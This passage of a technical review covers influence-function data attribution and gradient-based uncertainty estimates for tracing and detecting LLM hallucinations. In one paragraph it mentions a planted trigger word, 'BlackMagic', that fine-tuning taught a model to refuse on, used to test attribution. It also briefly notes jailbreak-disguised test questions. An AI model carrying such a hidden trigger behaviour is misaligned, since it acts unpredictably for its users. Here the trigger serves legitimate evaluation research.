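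Other results at this scale are mixed. According to *Under the Influence*, Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. They searched a small part of the training corpus, which may not have contained all the sources.

### Invented facts with known sources

Real facts leave it unclear what a model already knew. Yu and colleagues avoided this by inventing functions that always return the same value. They added new tokens for the functions and their values to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short documents about each function in styles such as tutorials and cheat sheets. After fine-tuning the model on these, they asked questions whose wording and inputs appear in none of the documents. If $N$ documents state a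 fact, Recall@$N$ is the share of them that a method places among its top $N$. These are the results for 50 facts:

| Documents per fact | Passes through each document | TRAK | EK-FAC | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

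Guessing would score 0.02 in every row. Weaker learning cannot explain the decline, since the models answered 89% of the questions correctly with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. Each fact also appeared about 200 times in training in every row (the first column multiplied by the second), so the rows differ in how many documents share the credit for a fact.

Compressing the gradients explains some of the sharp drop in TRAK's recall. The scores above use 4,000 numbers per gradient, but with 126,976 numbers, TRAK's recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues found that the number of facts generally had less effect than the number of documents, but with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when they doubled the number of facts from 50 to 100.

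They then added one distractor for every document, a single line stating that some other function returns the same value, in the same format as the question. Average recall fell to zero for TRAK and from 0.59 to 0.06 for EK-FAC, while BM25 still scored 0.96. Length accounts for part of EK-FAC's drop. A document's score is an average over its tokens, and a real document has about 240 tokens, compared with 12 for a distractor, so irrelevant words dilute the real document's score far more. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall back to 0.44.

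BM25 scores almost perfectly because each function has a unique name, which occurs in the question and in every document about the function. Retrieval is much harder without such a shortcut. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, paraphrases of them, and lookalikes that keep an article's topic but leave out the facts needed for the answer. Across nine open-weight models, the best of seven retrieval methods had a Recall@10 of 35.0%, and the paper's own ranker, trained on labelled examples, reached 52.2%. Most of the test conditions also disguised the question with jailbreak techniques (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), so the lookalikes are not the only reason for the low scores. The ranker also ranks documents by whether they support an answer, and a document that supports an answer may not be the one that caused it.

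### The log-odds and top-token repair

Yu and colleagues then switched to log-odds gradients, so that tokens the model already predicts well kept their weight. They also scored each document by the average score of its ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows average recall before and after both changes.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
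| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across all the tests, the gain ranged from 35 points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. Without distractors, nearly all of the gain came from the log-odds. With distractors, both the log-odds and the top ten tokens were necessary. In one model, the recall of gradient similarity rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the log-odds alone, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, and 1.00 with both. TrackStar still failed on distractors, and Yu and colleagues suspect that its scaling of gradients favours short documents.

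The routing rules are a harder test. Each rule sends a type of object, such as luggage or fruit, to one of two queues depending on a single property. The question then describes an object with a new name and a new combination of properties. All the rules share the same two answers, so a document about fruit trains the model to produce the same words as a document about luggage. The shared answers make the test more realistic in one respect, since a real corpus may mention hundreds of people born in Linz. No gradient method came close to BM25 on these rules, even after the repair.

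The repair also requires choosing how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger for the routing rules than for the functions, and with real data there would be no known sources to tune it on. The models were also unusual, because fine-tuning had lowered their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 16 to 30 points. Computing time is another obstacle, since scoring 5,000 documents with EK-FAC and two simpler methods took 39 hours on one processor, while BM25 took seconds.

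### Removing the highest-ranked documents

A method might miss the documents that state a fact and still find the ones that affect the model's answer. Yu and colleagues checked this by counterfactual retraining on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5, on 1.56 million exercises and picked 50 facts that it got right only after fine-tuning. Of the exercises, 11,522 stated one of those facts. They used each method to choose the same number of exercises to remove, then fine-tuned the original model again without them. With nothing removed, the retrained models got 86% of the 50 facts right.

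| Exercises removed | Share of the fact-stating exercises among them | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's, as published | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK's, with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| Gradient similarity's, as published | 8% | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient similarity's, with both changes | 18% | 23 | 8 |
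| EK-FAC's, as published | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's, with both changes | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every exercise that stated the facts caused a drop of only 9 points, so the models could usually answer without them. The most likely explanation is saturation, meaning that the original model may have been close to stating these facts already and may have needed the exercises mainly to learn what sort of answer each question called for. An exercise about another engraver's birthplace would teach that as well as one about Reisz. Removing the exercises EK-FAC chose also hurt performance on other facts of the same kinds, which fits this explanation. But the damage to the 50 facts was about three times as large, so EK-FAC's choices were not just generally useful examples.

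On this test, the repaired scores predicted the effect of removal far better than the labels did. That supports influence functions as a measure of what changed during fine-tuning. It gives less support to using them to trace facts, because the model may have learned most of these facts in pre-training, in which case their real sources were not among the candidates.

### Filtering a fact out of pre-training

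Training models from scratch avoids the problem of earlier knowledge. *Under the Influence* compares pairs of GPT-2-type models, one trained on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the evidence for certain facts. The researchers removed every sentence that named both of a fact's entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named only that entity. The two corpora were a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first among an average of 32 options in three different wordings.

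| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough evidence in the corpus | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known by the model trained on everything | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Known by the model trained on filtered text | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the first model knew | 52 | 261 |
| Best precision among the top ten sentences | 35% | 26% |

Few facts depended measurably on the filtered sentences, and the counts of lost facts, 52 on Common Corpus and 261 on Wikipedia, are probably overestimates. On Common Corpus, the net fall of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so if the filtered model lost 52, it must also have gained about 30. On Wikipedia, the same arithmetic gives roughly 158 gains against the 261 losses. The researchers attribute gains to the disappearance of competing answers. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for instance, the model could answer Prague when asked for the capital of the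 Czech Republic. But the two models in each pair were also trained on their text in different orders, and with only one pair per corpus, it is impossible to tell how many of the gains and losses were due to chance.

For the facts that only the first model knew, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one. They searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the filtered sentences for that fact, and counted a sentence as a hit if it named both entities. A precision of 26% is far better than chance in a pool that size, but about three in four of the top ten sentences still didn't name both. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC) close behind.

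BM25 did worse than either here because the comparison subtracted one search from another. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ in one word, so the subtraction left a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the right answer alone.

### Errors or indirect evidence

On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. Either the method picked the wrong sentences or the model learned the fact from text that never states it.

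Some of the choices look like plain errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives too much weight to a lone name in a very short text. Other top sentences expressed the right relation about the wrong thing, for example by mentioning Germany and "capital of" when the question was about France.

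But the precision figure counts sentences that name only one entity as misses, even though they may help a model learn the fact. The filter had removed many such sentences, which may be part of why the second model failed to learn it. Oji and colleagues' experiment with Persian text also suggests that such sentences contribute to learning.

Research on grammar shows more directly that influence functions can find indirect evidence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small models on Wikipedia text and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between a verb and its subject. For each phenomenon, they retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential sentences among those that do not directly illustrate it. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.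 Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 direct illustrations in the five cases where there were enough of them. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon, since removing the sentences chosen for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

However, a birthplace is an arbitrary fact, not a general pattern like grammar. Thousands of sentences can help a model learn how verbs agree, but a report on a flood in Linz gives it no reason to connect the town with Reisz. The report might still make "Linz" a more likely answer to any question about a birthplace, in which case it would influence the answer without being a source of the fact. One way to test this would be to retrain the model without the highest-ranked sentences that name a single entity, and compare the result with retraining without random sentences about the same entity.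 The results so far suggest that both explanations are partly right, since the fragments are probably errors and some of the other sentences probably did affect what the model learned.

### Whether the methods agree

Someone tracing a real answer has no labels to check the result against, so they might compare it with the result of a second method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods form four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family and little between families. Agreement between families varied by task but was stable across models.

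Methods from different families nevertheless do about equally well on some benchmarks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because they agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. To test this, they used the difference between one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. But a classifier with a single input and no constant term can do little except copy the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

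$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A weak correlation of 0.2 already gives an accuracy of 60%. So this is largely the same agreement on a more flattering scale, and it doesn't explain much about the benchmarks.

Agreement between two methods would not prove them right, either. Distractors misled nearly all the gradient methods in Yu and colleagues' tests, so two of those methods could easily have picked the same wrong document. Disagreement is a more practical problem, because the user would have no obvious way to choose between the results. For example, a gradient method might trace "Graz" to a printer's biography while a word search traces it to an auction list.

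### What a low score says about ignorance

If someone traces a model's answer about Reisz and no highly ranked document gives his birthplace, the model may never have learned it, but the failed search is weak evidence of that. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the tracing method places a supporting document in the top 500 for 55% of those known facts, the upper end of Ruis and colleagues' range. Assume, generously, that the method never does so for the other 40. The search then fails on those 40 and on 27 of the facts the model knows, so a failure raises the probability that the model doesn't know an answer from 40% to only about 60%.

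The method will also find supporting documents for some facts that the model never learned, because a document can state a fact without teaching it. *Under the Influence* still offers some evidence that rankings reflect learning. More of the top ten sentences generally named both entities when the full model had learned the fact from the filtered text than when it had not. This difference held on Wikipedia under most definitions of learning, but there was no clear pattern on Common Corpus, where stricter definitions left few facts to compare. The difference is also an average over many facts, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, whereas a user who doesn't know where Reisz was born can trace only the answer the model gave.

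The size of the scores doesn't show whether the training data supports a fact, because low scores across all documents are as consistent with many supporting documents as with none. With ordinary gradients, scores also shrink whenever the model is confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. TrackStar and similar methods measure only the angle between two gradients, so their scores don't reflect how large a document's effect is.

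A low influence score can be better evidence about whether a document contributed to an answer than about whether the model knows the fact. If a method reliably finds planted facts of the same kind in the same model, and it gives Reisz's biography a low score, the biography probably had little to do with the answer. The model could still have learned his birthplace from a museum catalogue. Asking the model the question in several wordings tests more directly whether it knows, and takes far less computation.

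## Measuring uncertainty with the mathematics of influence

Low influence scores can mean either that no document supports an answer or that many do. The inverse Hessian in the influence formula could help separate these cases, because it also gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In theory, that estimate is high for a fact that never appears in the corpus and low for one that appears often.

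### The variance of a prediction

Suppose that all the settings of the weights that fit the training data about equally well lie close to the trained weights, $\theta^*$. An answer's probability then changes roughly in a straight line between them,

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the probability. Only the last term varies, so the epistemic variance is

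$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx g^{\top} C\, g.$$

Here $C$ is the parameter covariance, a matrix that records how much each weight varies between settings and which weights vary together. Statisticians call this the delta method, and Grünefeld and colleagues base their uncertainty estimate on it.

If the loss curves steeply in some direction, even a small move that way worsens the fit to the training data, so the settings can't differ much there. In a flat direction they can differ a lot. The Laplace approximation therefore replaces $C$ with the inverse Hessian divided by the number of training documents, $N$. The variance then looks very like the influence of a document $z$ on an answer $q$:

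$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g, \qquad \text{influence} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

If the document is the answer itself, the second expression is what *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) calls self-influence. For an answer of one token, $L$ is $-\log p$ and $g$ is $-p\,\nabla L(q)$, so the variance is $p^2$ times this self-influence. An answer is uncertain in this sense if training on it once more would change its probability a lot.

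Researchers used this connection before they applied it to language models. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) uses influence functions to estimate a model's uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) adds up the squared influences of all $n$ training examples and divides by $n^2$. The result estimates only the variance that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. If no training example is relevant to a fact, the result is zero, even though the model has learned nothing about that fact.

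### Exposure and uncertainty in the toy model

In the toy model, each fact is a single number $w$, and the corpus states it $n$ times. The toy model's loss also describes a statistical model in which each statement is a measurement of $w$ with noise of variance 1, and $w$ has a variance of 1 before training. The prediction is $w$, so $g$ is 1. The Hessian of the summed loss is $n+1$, so the variance is $1/(n+1)$.

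| Copies | Value learned | Variance | Rise in variance after deleting one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.000099 |

The value learned is always 1 minus the variance, so deleting a copy raises the uncertainty by as much as it lowers the value. *Forgetting to Improve* (2026) uses "epistemic influence" to mean how much removing an example changes the variance, and derives a formula for it in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples.

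Exposure, influence and uncertainty therefore change together here. A low influence score is ambiguous on its own, but the variance distinguishes the two cases, because it is about 0.01 for a fact with a hundred copies and 1 for a fact with none.

Even here, the variance depends only on the number of statements, not their content. Ten statements that Anton Reisz was born in Graz give the same variance, 0.091, as ten statements that he was born in Linz.

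### Why shared weights break the link

A real network has no separate weight for each fact. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that in linear regression the variance measures how well the data cover an example's direction. Statements about one fact can therefore reduce the uncertainty about another.

Suppose that a corpus states a hundred times that a printer called Reisz was born in Graz, and never gives the engraver's birthplace. Each man is a list of features of length 1, and the model multiplies the features by its weights to score "Graz". If the two lists have nothing in common, the engraver's score is 0 and its variance is 1, as in the toy model. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, his score is 0.98 and its variance is

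$$\frac{0.99^2}{101} + (1-0.99^2) \approx 0.030.$$

A fact with about 33 copies would have that variance, but the corpus never states this one. Kaplan and colleagues found interference between similar names, which suggests that language models can make this kind of mistake.

Turning scores into probabilities weakens the link further. The gradient of a probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so it shrinks whenever the model is nearly certain, whether or not the model is correct. If the log-odds gradient stays the same, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the squared length of $g$ about 640 times smaller.

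Unfamiliar questions don't necessarily have high variance either. As Grünefeld and colleagues note, a linear classifier can't be very uncertain about an example far from its decision boundary, even if the example is unlike the training data.

### Attribution from perturbed and sampled models

If the weights vary with covariance $C$, the losses on an answer $q$ and a training document $z$ have a covariance of roughly $\nabla L(q)^{\top} C\,\nabla L(z)$. Replacing $C$ with the inverse Hessian gives the influence formula again. Anyone who can produce many slightly different versions of a model can therefore estimate influence without computing a Hessian, by running each version on both texts and computing the covariance of the losses.

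Pan and colleagues produce each version by fine-tuning on a random subset of the data, with a random weight on a term that contains each example's gradient. They prove that the covariance of the losses matches the influence formula on average, up to a constant, if the changes are small and the Hessian equals the average outer product of the training gradients.

To test the scores, they retrained an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and measured how well the scores predicted the resulting losses. The correlation was 0.130, higher than TRAK's and LoGra's and about level with EK-FAC's. This is low in absolute terms, and the curve they fitted to their results levels off at 0.16 as the number of trained versions grows. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 maths examples. Removing the examples their method ranked highest lowered accuracy more than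 removing those LoGra ranked highest.

The method can work with only losses and a way to fine-tune, so Pan and colleagues also applied it to OpenAI's GPT models through the company's API. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 500 of which taught the model to refuse whenever the word "BlackMagic" appeared. In their sample queries, the top-ranked examples for such a refusal consistently included planted ones. However, 500 examples with an identical reply are much easier to find than the source of a single fact, such as a person's birthplace. The method also covers only the fine-tuning data, not the text from which GPT models learned most of their facts.

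Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the Bayesian influence function, which samples the weights instead. Many small, noisy training steps from the trained weights $w^*$ produce settings that follow the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term favours settings that fit the training data, and the second keeps the samples near $w^*$. The influence of document $i$ on answer $j$ is then

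$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\big).$$

The expression has a minus sign because giving more weight to a supporting document lowers the answer's loss. To a first approximation, it equals the usual influence formula with damping, but it also reflects higher-order structure in the loss that a Hessian misses.

The method matched EK-FAC at predicting the results of retraining an image classifier, but did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. The method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia model they timed, but the comparison covered only 18 queries and 400 training passages. EK-FAC's most time-consuming step runs once, at the start, and a larger job would spread that time over more queries and passages.

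Both groups evaluated these covariances only as attribution. The variance of a single answer's loss across the same models would estimate epistemic uncertainty with almost no extra computation. Comparing this variance with the accuracy of the answers would test whether the estimate is good enough to predict hallucinations.

### Gradient length as a measure of uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues needed a measure that works on one finished model without its training data. They assumed every weight varies equally and independently, so $C$ becomes the identity matrix and the variance becomes $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the squared length of the gradient. For longer answers, $g$ is the gradient of the average token probability. The matching aleatoric estimate is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tokens. Both take a single backward pass, which made the method 46 to 107 times faster than semantic entropy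 and the other baselines.

They ignore curvature mainly because outsiders would have to compute the Hessian from substitute text. They trained small classifiers on symmetrical problems, then computed one Hessian from the top half of the data and another from the bottom half. Each Hessian made the uncertainty too low in the half it was computed from and too high in the other. On a problem with concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to the bottom half was 0.05 with the top-half Hessian, 19.1 with the bottom-half Hessian and 1.06 with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.

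They found the same bias in a small language model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. With a Hessian computed from computing posts alone, uncertainty on computing posts was 0.28 times what it should have been relative to the other topics, while uncertainty on posts about politics and religion was too high by a factor of 1.88. The identity matrix kept the ranking of posts closer to that of the full Hessian (a rank correlation of 0.979) than any single-topic Hessian did (0.920 to 0.962). A sample from all four topics did slightly better (0.984), but an outsider can't tell whether a substitute corpus is that representative. If the corpus contained nothing about engravers, its Hessian would make every answer about engravers look too uncertain.

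Using the identity in place of the inverse Hessian has a serious drawback for factual recall, however. In the toy model, $g$ is 1 for every fact, so its squared length is 1 whether the fact appears in the corpus a hundred times or never, and all the information about exposure is in the Hessian. Real gradients do vary, and Grünefeld and colleagues cite evidence that training shrinks the loss gradients of well-learned examples, so some trace of exposure may remain. They also argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian of a large model nearly proportional to the identity anyway, but in that case the damped Hessian loses much of the same information. In an average loss over a billion documents, ten copies of a fact might add around $10^{-8}$ to the curvature, which even a small damping term would hide.

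On small classification problems, where they could sample the weights directly, the squared gradient length had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.99 with the sampled variance. They then tested whether it predicts correct answers in four language models, all in compressed versions that store the weights at lower precision. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
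| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over exact wording | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate (squared gradient length) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the squared gradient length performed close to chance and P(True) was clearly best. On TruthfulQA, the two estimates combined performed best. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a distorted fact as firmly as a true one, so different settings of the weights need not disagree when the model answers a trivia question wrongly. TruthfulQA questions set a popular answer against a true one, and this conflict may show up in the gradient. P(True) may do badly there because the model judges its own answer using the same beliefs that the questions target.

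The explanation fits the engraver example, where a wrong answer has a low variance. But P(True) separated right from wrong trivia answers in the same models, so those models contained a usable signal that the gradient length did not capture. Gradients also account for only part of the result on TruthfulQA. The aleatoric estimate, which uses only token probabilities, scored 0.60 alone, and adding the gradient raised this by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054).

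The relation between gradient length and correctness also didn't transfer between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. They note that each model has its own unknown scale, but scale alone can't change an AUROC. A classifier with one input can only keep or reverse the order of the answers, so the models must differ in whether longer gradients go with right answers or wrong ones. Dividing by the size of the weights didn't help on average. For OLMo on TriviaQA, it changed the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55, which is the change that reversing the order of the answers would produce.

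### Classifiers trained on gradient directions

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, report much better results from gradients, using a different design:

1. After each question, they append a fixed reply such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately" and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply, layer by layer.
2. They average these gradients over questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined, which gives reference gradients for each layer.
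3. For a new question, they measure the cosine similarity between its gradients and the references.
4. A small neural network, trained on marked examples, predicts the outcome from these similarities.

Each similarity resembles an influence score without a Hessian, but uses groups of marked questions instead of training documents. Cosine similarity discards the gradient's length, which is the only part of the gradient that Grünefeld and colleagues' epistemic estimate uses.

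Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the method's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's highest token probability and 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. Kamat and colleagues report a gain in accuracy of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence baselines. They also claim a gain of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy, but their table of results shows only 3 to 6.

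These gains may not come from the gradients themselves. The method learns from answers marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy and token probability use such labels at most to set a threshold. The only trained baseline was a probe on the last layer's hidden state, which may not be the best layer to use. The classifier may also simply learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, because the fixed reply doesn't depend on the model's answer. Training a classifier on the question text alone would show how much of the result this explains.

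The paper also describes splitting the questions into reference and training halves, but it doesn't mention a separate test set. It reports the best of several configurations, which differed by up to 2 points. Accuracy was similar on all four question sets, but that doesn't mean a classifier trained on one set would work on another.

The method was far better at predicting whether a model would answer at all, with 94% to 99% accuracy. This is less surprising, since "Sure" and "Unfortunately" are natural ways to begin an answer and a refusal.

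### Gradient sensitivity and confident errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, try to catch the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses with a score called EPGS, which needs no trained classifier. They pick out the main named entity in the model's answer, such as "Graz", and compute the gradient of its loss in the last layer. Then they add random noise to the numerical representation of the question and compute the gradient again. The score is

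$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g_{\text{clean}},\,g_{\text{noisy}})\big).$$

The uncertainty score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction. The idea is that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so small changes barely affect the loss for that fact but affect it more for a memorised error.

This seems to contradict the toy model because the two concern different curvatures. In the toy model, more copies of a fact increase the curvature of the whole training loss. Liew and colleagues measure the curvature of the loss on a single answer, and they found that their score has a correlation of 0.855 with it. In a language model, the loss on a single answer tends to flatten as the answer's probability approaches 1.

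Their mathematical argument fits the score less well. It assumes that the gradient without noise is zero, in which case $S$ would always be zero too. In practice, the gradient's length contains the factor $1-p$, so an improbable entity tends to score high even before the noise has any effect. The baselines don't include the probability of the entity's tokens, so part of the score's success may come from ordinary confidence.

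Across all TriviaQA answers, EPGS had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in three models, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. To isolate confident errors, Liew and colleagues then kept only questions for which five sampled answers largely agreed in meaning.

| Model and question set | Semantic entropy | Best baseline | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
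| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |

The large gains are on SQuAD, which Liew and colleagues describe as a test of grounding answers in a supplied text. On the two sets that test factual recall, the lead over the best baseline is 0.005 to 0.027. Semantic entropy also does better than it would if the sampled answers all agreed, so the filter probably let through some answers the model was unsure about.

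The noise level also affects the results. On SQuAD with Llama 2, the AUROC over all answers ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level, but on TriviaQA it varied by less than 0.02.

Liew and colleagues concede that the score may flag rare facts as errors, because a model has to memorise both from few examples. If the corpus gives Reisz's birthplace only once and the model correctly answers "Linz", EPGS might reject the answer because the fact appeared so rarely in training.

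### Whether the results conflict

The three methods compute different gradients and keep different parts of them, so near-chance performance in one paper does not necessarily contradict an AUROC above 0.8 in another.

| | Squared gradient length | Grad Detect | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of | Average probability of the answer's tokens | Loss on a fixed reply | Loss on the answer's main entity |
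| Part used | Length | Direction in each layer | Length, and change of direction under noise |
| Use of marked answers | To fit a one-input classifier | To build references and train a network | None |
| Models | Four, compressed | Eleven, 1B to 12B | Three, 7B to 8B |
| Marking | Language-model judge | Language-model judge | Similarity to the reference answer |
| AUROC on TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.76–0.83 |
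| Semantic entropy on TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Model's own judgement on TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.63–0.73 |

The choice between the probability and the loss affects the score. For tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient of the probability is 0.09 in both cases, while the factor $1-p$ in the gradient of the loss is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The squared gradient length can therefore be the same for a very uncertain answer and a fairly confident one, while EPGS is more likely to rank them correctly.

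The last two rows suggest that the experiments differ just as much. Semantic entropy barely beats chance in one paper and works fairly well in the other two. On versions of Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.56 in Grünefeld and colleagues' experiment and 0.71 in Liew and colleagues'. The model's judgement of its own answer is the best score in one experiment and the worst in another, perhaps because Grünefeld and colleagues showed the model several alternative answers before asking it to judge its own. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, warn that papers mark answers by different rules but compare the results as if the rules were the same.

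The negative result therefore applies only to the length of one gradient. The gradient's direction or its response to noise could still provide a useful signal. *AURORA* (2026) describes another detector, based on how a gradient update would rotate a model's weight matrices, and reports good results across four model families and on new kinds of task.

Two comparisons would help settle what these detectors measure. The first would run all the detectors on the same answers and compare them with the answer's log-probability and a classifier trained on the same labels. The second would use a model with public training text, such as the OLMo model that Grünefeld and colleagues tested. It would check whether any gradient score correlates with co-occurrence counts in that text, and whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones among facts with similar counts.

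## Explaining individual wrong answers from training data

A score that flags "Graz" as a doubtful birthplace for Anton Reisz leaves two things unexplained: why the model failed to answer "Linz", and why it chose Graz instead of some other town. (Why it answered at all is a further matter, and may involve the refusal circuit that Lindsey and colleagues saw misfire.)

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause of "Graz" | What the corpus would contain | What would support this explanation |
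|---|---|---|
| No relevant text | Nothing that gives or implies Reisz's birthplace | Adding such a text to the training data makes the model answer "Linz" |
| A stronger association with someone else | Many documents about a printer from Graz called Reisz | Removing the printer's documents makes "Graz" disappear |
| A false statement | A page that places the engraver's birth in Graz | Removing or correcting that page changes the answer |
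| A template filled with a likely value | Many other engravers born in Graz | The model also gives "Graz" for invented engravers |

The first cause explains only why "Linz" is missing, so one of the others must also contribute. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traces hallucinated facts back to pre-training corpora, divides errors into three types: the correct fact was in the data (A), an incorrect one was (B), or neither was (C). An error can be both A and B, for example when a corpus contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya. Type B also includes text that is misleading out of context, such as, in Reisz's case, what might be a line from a historical novel.

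These types describe what the corpus contains, which may not be what caused the answer. A model could have learned nothing from the page that places Reisz in Graz and still answer "Graz" because of the printer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that base models make errors even when every statement in their training data is true, so an error doesn't require a false source. To identify the cause, someone has to change the data or, if that isn't possible, the question.

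### Fragments of a question that trigger a false answer

If an association with something else produced an error, part of the question should be enough to bring the false answer back, whatever text surrounds it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, search for that part. They call it a subsequence, meaning some of the question's tokens in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a fragment $s$ and an output $o$ is

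$$\Psi(o,s) = \log\frac{P(o \text{ in the output} \mid s \text{ in the input})}{P(o \text{ in the output})}.$$

If a name appears in 2% of all outputs, but in 20% of outputs when the input contains the fragment, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. When fragments act independently, their scores add up, and the model gives a false answer if the fragments that favour it have a higher total score than those that favour the right one.

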